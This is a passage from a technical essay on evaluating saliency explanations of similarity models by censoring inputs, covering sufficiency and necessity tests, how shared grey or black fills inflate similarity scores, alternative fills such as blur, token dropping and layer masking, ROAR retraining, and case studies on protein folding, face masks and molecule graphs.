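An obvious remedy is to test for both properties. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls a region necessary, within the tolerance, if removing it brings the output down to roughly what the model gives a fully censored input. It then combines the two errors:

$$\Delta=\alpha\,|f(x)-f_S(x)|+(1-\alpha)\,|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\varnothing|$$

Here $f_{\bar S}(x)$ is the output with *S* removed, $f_\varnothing$ is the output with everything censored, and α sets the balance between the two. With α set to one half and $f_\varnothing$ set to 0 (because two all-zero embeddings have no defined cosine), the combined error in the four-patch example is 0.47 for the dogs, 0.42 for the grass, and 0.07 for both together. The explanation that includes both causes correctly gets the lowest error. The measure needs a limit on the size of the region, because keeping the whole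 image gives an error of zero.

The paper also proves that a sufficient region and a necessary region must overlap if the original score and the fully censored score are far enough apart. If the regions didn't overlap, removing the necessary one would leave the sufficient one visible, so the score would have to both stay near its original value and fall to its fully censored value. When the gap is large enough, passing the censoring test therefore shows that the highlighted region overlaps every necessary region, which is much more than sufficiency alone.

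The proof assumes that at least one of the regions keeps its property when more of the input is added. The ladybug and the four-patch example both break this assumption for sufficiency. In the latter, the dogs alone score 1.00, adding the car and the person lowers the score to 0.69, and then adding the grass raises it to 0.86. Running both tests is still worthwhile, but passing them doesn't prove that a region is the one the model used.

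### When the similarity does not survive

A low score after censoring is also inconclusive, because a faithful explanation can fail the test. Suppose a face verification network gives a high score only when the eyes, nose and mouth all match. An explanation that correctly ranks the eyes first will fail if the highlighted region is only large enough to include the eyes.

Kelly and Chockler give an extreme example from classification. ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set of pixels produced the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, so it would pass a test based on the label but fail one based on the confidence. A larger region reached 0.757, higher than the whole image. Similarity models have no label to preserve, so their score is like the confidence in this example. Compositional networks should be especially prone to such failures.

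The censored input can also confuse the model, particularly if it looks like nothing in the training data. Adding a few pixels from the same photograph changed the model's answer from ladybug to newt. Someone who tested that slightly larger region would have concluded that it was a bad explanation, although it contained the whole region that passed.

The removal test helps interpret a failure. If the score also collapses when the region is removed, the region probably mattered and the explanation was incomplete. If the score doesn't change, the explanation looks wrong, but this isn't conclusive. If a model requires any three of four matching parts, its score will collapse when only one part is visible and stay the same when only one is removed, although every part contributes.

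### Both properties measured on proteins

*ExplainableFold* (Tan and Zhang, 2023) measured sufficiency and necessity in an early study of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and the aim was to find which ones determine the predicted shape. The test compares the predictions before and after censoring, so it has the same form as the test for similarity models, although AlphaFold isn't one. The TM-score is a standard measure of how closely two protein structures match, and the test counts two predictions as the same fold if they score above 0.5.

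Tan and Zhang censored a residue by relabelling it as an unknown amino acid and leaving its place in the chain. They then used gradient descent to solve two separate problems. For necessity, they looked for the smallest set of residues whose censoring changes the fold. For sufficiency, they looked for the largest set they could censor without changing the fold, and took the remaining residues as the explanation. They compared the residues identified in each case with random residues and with residues conserved across related proteins.

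| Choice of residues | Share removed | Proteins whose fold changed | Share kept | Proteins whose fold survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Conserved by evolution | 33% | 16% | 51% | 42% |
| ExplainableFold | 31% | 40% | 49% | 76% |

ExplainableFold does much better than the alternatives on both measures. But keeping a random half of the residues preserved the fold in 36% of proteins, so the fold's survival in a single protein is weak evidence that the residues kept were the important ones. Removing the conserved residues changes the fold more than twice as often as removing random ones, but keeping them preserves it only slightly more often. Tan and Zhang suggest that a protein may tolerate changes to these residues poorly even though they don't contain enough information to determine its shape.

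Some of ExplainableFold's lead comes from the design of the comparison. Its search optimises the same TM-score that is then used to evaluate it, while the other two methods don't use AlphaFold's predictions. Tan and Zhang also score each set of residues only on the property they optimised it for, so the results don't show whether any one set is both sufficient and necessary.

AlphaFold also takes an alignment of related proteins as input, and rebuilding that alignment at every step would have been impractical. Tan and Zhang rebuilt it from the censored sequence every 100 steps, and the TM-score changed sharply when they did. In the search for sufficient residues on one protein, the score fell too low and the algorithm had to restore some residues. The old alignment had apparently been helping to preserve the fold.

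### What later work on proteins adds

More recent results give another reason to be careful when a predicted structure survives. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced residues in 200 proteins with substitutes chosen to be as disruptive as possible. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold with 40% of the residues changed. The predictions of ESMFold, a system from Meta that doesn't use alignments, changed after far fewer substitutions. With 40% of one protein's residues changed, AlphaFold 3's prediction had a TM-score of 0.753 against its original, and ESMFold's had 0.293.

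Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on memorized structures, though they think the alignment may also compensate for the changes. They didn't check in a laboratory how the altered proteins would fold. They also studied a later version of AlphaFold than Tan and Zhang did, and used wrong residues where Tan and Zhang used unknown ones. Even so, a predicted fold can evidently survive because the model barely responds to the sequence, not because the remaining residues are special.

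Searching for an explanation by gradient descent risks changing the model's prediction without changing the protein. Kłos, Bender and Kades (2026), in *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization*, looked for small changes that would flip a model's prediction about a protein, for example from unstable to stable. Unconstrained gradient descent on the protein's embedding flipped the prediction every time, but every altered embedding decoded to the original sequence. Their own method, which keeps the search close to plausible proteins, flipped all the stability predictions with an average of 2.3 mutations, but only 19% of the fluorescence predictions. ExplainableFold is less exposed to this risk because it rounds its result to a definite list of residues.

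Other researchers have studied the model's internal states instead of its inputs. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke down those of ESMFold's language model into more interpretable features. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, did the same for the part of ESMFold that computes the protein's shape. They found that this part stores geometry mainly in its representation of pairs of residues, while the properties of single residues come from the language model. A list of important residues would not show the relations between residues, just as a heat map does not show which part of one image matches which part of another.

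Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, come closest to testing what a model used. They ran two proteins through ESMFold and copied internal states from one into the other, to see whether a region that would have folded as a helix became a hairpin, or the reverse. Copying the states at every stage produced the switch in about 40% of some 10,000 attempts. When they copied states at one stage at a time, the states for single residues changed the outcome early on, and the states for pairs changed it later. Censoring the input could not have revealed this order. In a related experiment on distant parts of the chain, copied pair states created new contacts in 46–73% of cases, compared with 6–9% for random changes of the same size.

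## Censoring one input or both

ExplainableFold had only one protein to censor, but a similarity model takes two inputs. Censoring both with the same fill can itself create similarity, which is the test's most serious weakness. If the tester covers both inputs completely with one plain colour, they become identical, and their cosine similarity is 1 whatever the originals showed.

### How grey patches create similarity

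The four-patch example used a fill with no features of its own. Suppose instead that the fill is grey and that each grey patch adds 2 to a fifth number in the embedding. The uncensored images contain no grey, so their similarity is still 0.86.

Now take an explanation that is plainly wrong: that the network matched the car in *x* with the person in *y*. Keeping only these two patches leaves three grey patches in each image. The embeddings are (0, 0, 2, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 6), so

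$$\cos=\frac{6\times 6}{\sqrt{40}\,\sqrt{40}}=\frac{36}{40}=0.90$$

The wrong explanation scores higher than the uncensored pair, and the whole score comes from the grey.

Leaving *x* whole prevents this, because *x* then contains no grey for the fill to match. The table gives the scores for both versions and for the removal test.

| Region | Kept, both censored | Kept, only *y* censored | Removed from both | Removed from *y* only |
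|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Car in *x*, person in *y* | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With only *y* censored, the person scores 0 and the dog 0.25, so the test separates a wrong explanation from a partly right one. The dog's score is well below the original 0.86, partly because the dog is the smaller of the two causes and partly because the grey in *y* lengthens the embedding without matching anything in *x*. With the featureless fill, the dog would have scored 0.56.

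The removal test also fails when both images are censored. Grass is the larger cause of the similarity, yet removing it from both images leaves the score unchanged at 0.86, because two grey patches in each image now match as strongly as the grass did. Removing the grass from *y* alone cuts the score to 0.31.

The problem gets worse as the highlighted region gets smaller. Suppose a network averages a 7 by 7 grid of cells, and a tester keeps ten cells in each of two images that have nothing in common and greys out the rest. If a grey cell counts as much as any other, the 39 grey cells in each image bring the score to at least 39²/(39² + 10²), or 0.94.

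A shared fill can also distort the explanations themselves. The value function of Hamilton and colleagues masks both images, and efficiency requires the scores of all the parts to add up to the full score minus the fully censored one. With a plain fill that is 0.86 − 1.00, so the parts of two quite similar images must share out a total of −0.14. (The invented scores for the two dogs put the fully censored pair at 0.20, which would take a fill that differs between the images, such as a blur of each.)

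### The missing button

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) give a related warning in *Why do These Match?*. A model might treat two garments as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. If both have the button, masking it in one picture lowers the score, but masking it in both leaves the score high. A tester who tried only the second case would wrongly conclude that the button didn't matter. Even a perfectly neutral fill wouldn't solve this problem, because the model counts the shared absence of a button as a match.

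One experiment compared the two approaches by making heat maps for fashion photographs and pictures of animals. One version altered only the query image, and the other altered the reference image as well. Each map was then scored by inserting pixels into a blank query, or deleting them from the original, in order of importance. On the fashion photographs, the maps made with a fixed reference scored better in all six comparisons (three methods on two tests). The largest gap was for RISE, a method that masks random sets of regions, which scored 46.8 on deletion with a fixed reference and 50.6 when both images were altered (lower is better). On the animal pictures, the maps made by altering both images scored better in four of the six comparisons, by about a point or less.

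The evidence for leaving the reference whole is modest, and the comparison was biased towards that approach. The scoring altered only the query, as the fixed-reference maps did. Altering both images also requires running the model once for every combination of alterations, so Plummer and colleagues could use only a few alterations of the reference.

Researchers still explain similarity by censoring both images. In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) divide each face into 13 areas, black out the same area in both photographs and measure the change in cosine similarity. They count the area as similar in the two faces if the score falls and as dissimilar if it rises. They describe this as masking the images fairly. However, the two black patches have nearly the same shape and position, so they probably match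 each other well. The two people's noses, for example, can then count as dissimilar merely because they resemble each other less than the black patches do.

### Shared masks in real networks

Real networks respond to shared fills too, as the invented four-patch network does. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, shrank pairs of random photographs, padded them back to full size and measured how far their cosine similarity moved from its original value. It moved much more with grey or black padding than with two methods that keep the fill out of the computation. The first, their own layer masking, makes a convolutional network process only the uncensored part of a picture. The second, token dropping, leaves the censored patches out of a transformer's input. The photographs shrank by the same amount in every case, so the shrinking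 can't explain the difference.

They also censored growing numbers of small squares in ImageNet photographs and measured the entropy of ResNet-50's answers, which is high when the answers are spread over many classes. Across all amounts of censoring, the entropy averaged 2.6 with black squares, 3.3 with grey squares and 5.7 with layer masking. With black squares, the network gave unrelated pictures the same few labels. Earlier work they cite found that pictures censored this way are often classified as mazes or crosswords.

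The pandemic provided a natural version of the experiment, with face masks as the fill. Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Face Recognition*, collected videos that 48 people had made of themselves at home, with and without masks, and ran four face recognition systems on them. They also drew the same style of blue mask onto unmasked faces. These are the average similarity scores for pairs of different people:

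| System | No masks | One real mask | Two real masks | Two simulated masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.303 | 0.299 | 0.318 | 0.330 |
| SphereFace | 0.133 | 0.039 | 0.267 | 0.344 |
| VGGFace | 0.597 | 0.545 | 0.569 | 0.611 |
| Commercial system | 1.63 | 1.67 | 6.74 | 5.85 |

The commercial system has its own scale, on which two unmasked pictures of the same person score 112 on average. Similarity scores between different people stayed level or fell when one picture was masked, but rose above the unmasked scores in all four systems when both pictures had simulated masks. Damer and colleagues suggest that similar masks may make different people look more alike.

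Masks also hide features that tell people apart, which alone could raise the scores. But real and simulated masks hide roughly the same features, and on the first three systems the scores were higher with the simulated masks, which all looked alike. On the commercial system the scores were higher with the real masks, and the pictures with simulated masks also varied less in lighting, so this is only moderate evidence that the fill affects the scores.

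The same data show why a correct explanation looks weak when only one input is censored. ArcFace's average score for two pictures of the same person was 0.702 without masks, 0.490 with one mask and 0.624 with two. The same person's eyes were visible in every picture, but the score fell far more when a masked face was compared with a whole face than when it was compared with another masked one.

### Five networks tested both ways

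Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022) made the most thorough comparison of one-sided and two-sided censoring in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks that had learned to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture. They produced a heat map for each image in a pair and evaluated the maps with three tests borrowed from classification. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance, while deletion starts from the full image and removes pixels in the same order. Average drop keeps only what the heat map highlights and measures how much of the score is lost.

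They ran a simultaneous and a conditional version of each test. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the images after *k* steps of insertion or deletion, the scores at that step are

$$s_k^{\text{sim}}=d(x_k,y_k),\qquad s_k^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\big[d(x_k,y)+d(x,y_k)\big]$$

Each step changes 224 pixels per image, and the result is the area under the curve of $s_k$. For average drop, let $e_x$ and $e_y$ be the images reduced to their maps. The simultaneous version is

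$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ d(x,y)-d(e_x,e_y)\big)}{d(x,y)}$$

averaged over all pairs. The conditional version replaces $d(e_x,e_y)$ with $d(e_x,y)$ and $d(x,e_y)$ in turn and averages the two results.

The table shows five of the 17 methods and variants tested on SimCLRv2 (1×), the narrower of two versions of that network. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for the other two tests.

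| Method | Insertion, both | Insertion, one | Deletion, both | Deletion, one | Drop, both | Drop, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.895 | 0.558 | 0.895 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.931 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.894 | 0.606 | 0.913 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.853 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.781 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.236 | 0.135 | 0.287 |
| Conditional Occlusion | 0.781 | 0.611 | 0.748 | 0.217 | 0.155 | 0.295 |
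| Pairwise Occlusion | 0.757 | 0.602 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.371 | 0.612 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by the score's sensitivity to it. When both images are reduced to their maps, it has the second-best average drop of the 17 methods, losing 0.048 of the similarity. When only one image is reduced, it has the worst, losing 0.931. In the deletion test, Pairwise Occlusion ranks best when both images lose pixels and worst when only one does, while SmoothGrad moves from second worst to best.

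Input × Gradient's two-sided areas for insertion and deletion are both 0.895. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so it keeps the lowest-ranked ones longest. The equal areas therefore mean that, on average, keeping the highest-ranked pixels preserved no more similarity than keeping the lowest-ranked ones, though the comparison is rough if the two tests used different fills. The one-sided areas are 0.558 for insertion and 0.102 for deletion, a large gap, as expected if the map identifies pixels that matter to the similarity.

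The size of the effect depends on the network. Across the five networks, Input × Gradient's two-sided loss ranges from 0.048 to 0.472, and its one-sided loss is always above 0.9. In three of them (both versions of SimCLRv2, and MoCo v3), Input × Gradient does better than Grad-CAM on the two-sided average drop and worse on the one-sided version. In Barlow Twins and SimSiam, Grad-CAM does better on both measures.

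Sammani and colleagues noticed that when both images are censored, the similarity score changes only gradually as pixels are added or removed. They suggest that the network can still compute the similarity from the context around the missing pixels in both images. They illustrate this with a pair in which a black box covers part of one image and the score stays high.

Context can't explain the results for Input × Gradient. A whole picture contains all the context that a damaged one does, so if context kept the score up, it would do so in the one-sided test too. Deleting pixels from one image gave an area of only 0.102, while deleting them from both, which leaves less context, gave 0.895. The average drop follows the same pattern. A pair kept about 7% of its similarity when one picture was reduced to its map, and about 95% when both were. Maps like these tend to be noisy, so the reduced pictures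 were probably dark with scattered specks, and two such pictures look alike. Context may account for more of the results with Grad-CAM, whose maps keep larger connected regions and whose losses in the two tests are closer together.

The similarity could come from the shared photograph as well as the shared fill. Both images in a pair are copies of one photograph, so what remains in one matches what remains in the other. Cosine similarity ignores how faint the remaining content is, so it would be high even if the fill had no features. Pairing copies of different photographs, each censored using its own map, would show how much similarity the censoring creates by itself.

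Sammani and colleagues designed Pairwise Occlusion to deal with the context problem. It makes its maps by hiding random regions of both images at once. On nearly all the measures, it did worse than the simpler Conditional Occlusion, which hides part of one image at a time. The researchers attribute this to Pairwise Occlusion giving every pixel in a hidden rectangle the same value. Their summary averages the simultaneous and conditional versions of each test, which obscures how strongly the two disagree. For example, Input × Gradient's two average drops combine into an unremarkable 0.49.

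### Scores that rise after masking

Masking can even make a pair more similar than it was. Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021), in *GAM*, introduced a method that makes heat maps for both classifiers and similarity models, so they could run the same tests on each. They multiplied every picture by its map, which darkens the pixels that the map ranks low. With $Y_i$ for the original score, $O_i$ for the score after masking and *N* for the number of cases, their two measures are

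$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i},\qquad \text{increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}(Y_i<O_i)$$

The second is simply the percentage of cases in which masking raised the score. For similarity they used 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, three from each class. With the better version of their method on ResNet101, the results were:

| Score | Average drop | Cases in which the score rose |
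|---|---|---|
| Classification | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| Dot product | 2.0% | 73.0% |

The percentages for similarity and classification aren't comparable, even though they suggest that the method explains similarity almost perfectly and classification much less well. A classifier's confidence can fall to nearly 0, but this network's embeddings contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated pictures tend to have a cosine similarity well above 0. The share of scores that rose doesn't depend on the scale in this way, so it needs another explanation.

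Masking may have raised the similarity by removing clutter. In the four-patch example with the featureless fill, hiding just the person in *y* raises the similarity from 0.86 to 0.93. The rise may also come from shared masking, in which two darkened pictures match because both are dark. This requires masking both images, and Barkan and colleagues don't state whether they did. It seems more likely that they did, because their method makes a map for each image in a pair and they tested how well both maps located the objects. However, their description would also fit a test that masked only one image.

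Some of the paper's other results suggest that masking raises the scores by removing clutter. The effect depended on which regions the maps kept, which wouldn't matter much if darkness alone raised the scores. Grad-CAM located the objects less accurately than the paper's own method did, and masking with its maps raised the cosine similarity of only 44% of pairs. For pairs with very small objects, the share was 56% with the paper's method and 28% with Grad-CAM. Masking also raised the classifier's confidence in almost 40% of photographs, which had no second picture to resemble.

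Baniecki and colleagues report a similar rise in a model that compares pictures with captions. They masked both inputs, and in one example removing redundant parts raised the similarity above its original value. Blanked-out pixels don't obviously resemble missing words, so removing clutter is the more natural explanation for this rise.

Removing clutter raises the cosine by shortening the embeddings, but this doesn't explain why the dot product, which isn't divided by their length, also rose in 73% of pairs. When no feature is negative, hiding a part with a featureless fill can only lower the dot product or leave it unchanged. Either the masking added features that the two pictures shared, or the network responded more strongly to the objects once their surroundings were dark.

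A control with mismatched pairs would separate the two explanations. It would apply the same masks to pairs of photographs with nothing in common and count how often their similarity rises. If it rises about as often as for matched pairs, the masking is responsible. If it rises much less often, removed clutter is the better explanation. Another control uses a different fill in each image. In the four-patch example, with grey in *x* and an unrelated colour in *y*, the dogs score 0.20, the grass 0.50, and the car and person 0.

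### Why one-sided censoring isn't enough

Censoring only one input avoids many of these problems, but the fill can still create similarity if it is made from the censored picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports an embedding similarity of 0.740 for ten pictures reduced to their highlighted regions with a grey fill, and 0.918 when the fill was a blurred copy of the picture. The regions were the same, so the difference comes from the colours and rough shapes that survive blurring.

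One-sided censoring also can't test the pairings in a second-order explanation. If *x* stays whole, the region in *y* gets the same score whichever part of *x* the explanation paired it with. An explanation that matches the grass in *y* with the grass in *x* and one that matches it with the dog in *x* would both score 0.53, and only censoring both images can distinguish them.

The sum used earlier for the two dogs offers a way out, because it corrects for the fill. With a plain fill, two fully censored images always score 1, so the only extra scores needed are the two with a single part visible. In the four-patch example with grey, it gives:

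| Parts kept | Only *y* censored | Both censored | Both censored, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Grass and grass | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Car and person | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Dog in *x*, grass in *y* | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The corrected score is higher for the grass than for the dog, and almost zero for the two false matches. The correction works this well because the invented network just adds up its patches. In a real network, a grey area also changes the features computed for the parts beside it, and subtracting the other scores removes only some of that effect.

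## What to put in place of the censored parts

Even a tester who censors only one input has to fill the gaps with something, because an image network normally takes a full grid of pixels. The network then processes the fill along with everything else. Ideally, the fill would erase the content and still leave a picture like those in the training data, but these aims conflict. A flat colour erases the content but makes the picture unlike the training data. A blur or a generated background looks more natural, but it keeps some of the old content or adds new content.

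The choice of replacement can determine whether a test works. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four ways of censoring patches of breast MRI scans, using a transformer that sorts the scans into three classes. It used a deletion test, in which censoring patches in the order given by a good map should produce a lower area under the confidence curve than censoring them in random order.

| Fill | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
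|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the scans' range | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 |
| White, far above the range | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 |
| No fill (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 |

When the censored parts are filled with the extreme black, every map looks useless. All the areas are close to one third, the confidence of a guess among three classes, so the classifier probably failed as soon as any black appeared. Attention masking, which stops the network from using the censored patches, clearly separates both maps from the random order. Filling with the scan's own darkest value separates them almost as well, so a plain fill can work if it stays within the range of values the model was trained on. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, but the comparison is about what it responded to.

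### From black squares to missing tokens

Most image networks first subtract the average colour of their training pictures, so a region set to zero after this step is mid-grey rather than black. Both colours erase the content completely and are easy to produce, but real things can also be these colours. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that their classifier often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when they blacked out the bird.

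Blur keeps the rough colours and shapes. Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that blur confused a network less than flat colours did, but they could still roughly tell what many completely blurred pictures showed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless describes blur and inpainting, which fills a gap to match its surroundings, as good candidates for erasing information, but notes that the field has not agreed on a best method.

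Noise erases the content but adds its own texture, and the score changes with each random draw. When Jain and colleagues gave every censored pixel a random colour, the results were very similar to those with black. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes the noise separately for each image to keep the censored image closer to the training data.

Filling the censored parts with generated content can make a picture look entirely normal. However, this requires a generative model, which may put back what the tester removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which is the most likely thing to fill a gap in the middle of a dog's face. In the test that keeps only the highlighted region, the model has to generate most of the picture, and it might surround the dogs kept from two pictures with similar lawns.

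The remaining option is to use no fill. A transformer divides a picture into patches and turns each into a token, and it can process any number of tokens. The tester can therefore drop the censored patches' tokens before the first layer that mixes tokens. The region's edges must then follow the patch grid, whose squares are usually 16 pixels wide. Convolutional networks can't skip patches as easily, but layer masking achieves something similar by changing the calculation at every layer.

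### Unfamiliar inputs

A heavily censored picture is unlike anything in most training sets, so a changed score may reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the loss of its content. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the censored ones. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on pictures censored this way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

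The choice of replacement matters more for a test that keeps a region than for one that removes it, because keeping a region that covers a tenth of the picture means censoring the other nine tenths. Most highlighted regions are compact, which may help, since Jain and colleagues found that a few very large censored patches did less damage than many small ones.

Jain and colleagues censored photographs patch by patch, blacking out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer. By the time they had censored a quarter of the picture, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to its content, while the transformer's were still related to it. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

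The bias also affected the explanations. The researchers made LIME explanations of the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the regions highlighted under any two colours agreed little more than random regions would. They then removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the answer changed. The ResNet's own explanation did no better on this test than a random one or one made for another network, while the transformer's own explanation was clearly the best of the four they tried.

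A bad fill can even make a random explanation score better than a good one. Balasubramanian and Feizi censored small squares in three different orders, using independent maps of the important regions, and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster.

| Order of censoring | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
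| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

When the fill was black or grey, censoring random squares did more damage than censoring the most important ones, because scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword. With layer masking, censoring the most important squares did more damage, as expected. Censoring superpixels instead of squares also gave the expected result, with every fill.

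Embeddings have the same problem as class scores. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui black out a region of an image and measure how far the image's embedding moves. They note that it could move because content is missing or because the censored picture is unfamiliar to the model. To address this, they make many altered copies of the picture, using changes common in training such as rotations and colour shifts, and compare the copies' embeddings with and without the black region. This should average out some quirks of a single picture, but the censored copies still contain the black region.

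### Retraining on censored pictures

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test picture, it replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. If the explanation found the informative pixels, accuracy should be low. The basic heat-map methods they tried did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy heat maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

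Retraining makes the network familiar with the fill, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is no longer the one they set out to explain. Their demonstration on artificial data shows why this matters. Only four of 16 features carried information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a false alarm. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model like theirs gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help cancel that noise. The original model therefore did depend on those 12 features, and retraining missed this because it measured the information in the data rather than what the model used.

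A similarity model retrained on censored pairs would learn new embeddings, and its scores might bear little relation to the original scores that needed explaining.

ROAR results also depend on the shape of the censored region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and only 28% when they removed one random rectangle, though neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring a heat map, which makes its regions more compact, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. A test that keeps the highlighted regions would probably favor scattered pixels instead, because they preserve a coarse view of the whole picture.

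A milder form of retraining is to censor parts of the input while training the model itself. When Jain and colleagues removed half the patches at random during training, the ResNet's own explanation finally beat the alternatives. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of interventions on the model, provided the training supported that kind of intervention. Masking qualifies only if the model saw masked contexts in training. This is a sensible standard for new models, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing model trained without masks.

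### Leaving the gap empty

Layer masking was designed for existing convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and a sharp boundary between the picture and a flat fill activates the filters that respond to edges. To avoid this, Balasubramanian and Feizi extend the uncensored region outwards at each layer by the width of the filter, giving each new cell the average value of its neighbours. They then apply the filter and keep only the results that depend on at least one uncensored cell. At the end, they average only the remaining cells. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of each picture removed in small squares. In a network that compares averaged cells, layer masking also excludes the fill's cells from the average, so two censored pictures can't match on them.

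Some of these experiments' results are specific to the networks used at the time. Jain and colleagues found that black squares disrupt a vision transformer much less than a ResNet, though dropping tokens works better still. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses token dropping to debug models, and shows pictures that, with the same regions masked, transformers still classify correctly and ResNet-50 gets wrong. The breast MRI study of 2026 reports that researchers in medical imaging still don't commonly mask attention, even when their models are transformers.

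### Replacement parts for molecules

Chemistry research has gone furthest in filling gaps with realistic content. A model that predicts a molecule's properties usually receives it as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. The usual way to censor an atom is to set its features to zero, but this leaves the bonds in place, so the model still receives the skeleton of the censored part. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the censored part with fragments that could plausibly occur there. Its two generators are CReM, which takes fragments from a database of known compounds, and DiffLinker, which builds them from individual atoms.

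One test of the fills used pairs of molecules that share a substructure. If the fill hides everything else, a model should predict the same solubility for both. For pairs whose differing parts attach at a single point, the average gap between the predictions was 2.81 without censoring, 2.08 with zeroed features and 1.68 with CReM. A perfect fill would bring it to zero. But CReM produced valid molecules for only 88% of these pairs, and for 53% of the pairs with several attachment points, so the averages cover different sets of pairs. CReM may have failed on the harder ones.

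The fill also changed how good the explanations looked. Janisiów and colleagues censored the atoms that an explanation had marked as raising or lowering a prediction, and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across five datasets, Grad-CAM scored 76–84% with zeroed features, 63–76% with CReM and 54–59% with DiffLinker. The researchers suspect that the leaked skeleton inflates the scores with zeroed features. The generated fragments could also be lowering the CReM and DiffLinker scores, since a new fragment has effects of its own, and DiffLinker often produces molecules that couldn't exist.

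### The outline of the censored region

A mask's shape can also carry information. A flat grey mask that exactly covers a dog leaves a grey silhouette of a dog. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether this matters by covering the main object in each photograph with a mask of exactly its shape. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which covers the same area but removes the outline. Accuracy was higher with the rearranged masks, since they leave parts of the object visible. But the difference was largest with layer masking, which suggests that the outline had helped the network somewhat when the masks were black or grey. For sunglasses and obelisks, whose shapes are distinctive, exact masks in black or grey lowered accuracy much less than layer masking. Colour may have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Training on pictures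 with grey patches made the network more tolerant of grey but did not stop it from using outlines.

The censoring test for similarity usually keeps the object and covers its surroundings, which leaves the same boundary as covering the object would. Two dog-shaped windows in a grey field can look alike whatever is inside them. For example, suppose we test the four-patch network with the explanation that wrongly matches the car in *x* with the person in *y*, using grey in both images. Suppose also that the two windows have the same shape, and that this shape adds 3 to a sixth number in each embedding. The embeddings of the censored images then have a dot product of 36 + 9 = 45 and lengths of 7, so their similarity is 45/49, or 0.92.

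Correcting for the fill doesn't solve the problem. With only one window visible, the score is 6/7, and with none it is 1, so the corrected score is

$$\frac{45}{49}-\frac{6}{7}-\frac{6}{7}+1\approx 0.20$$

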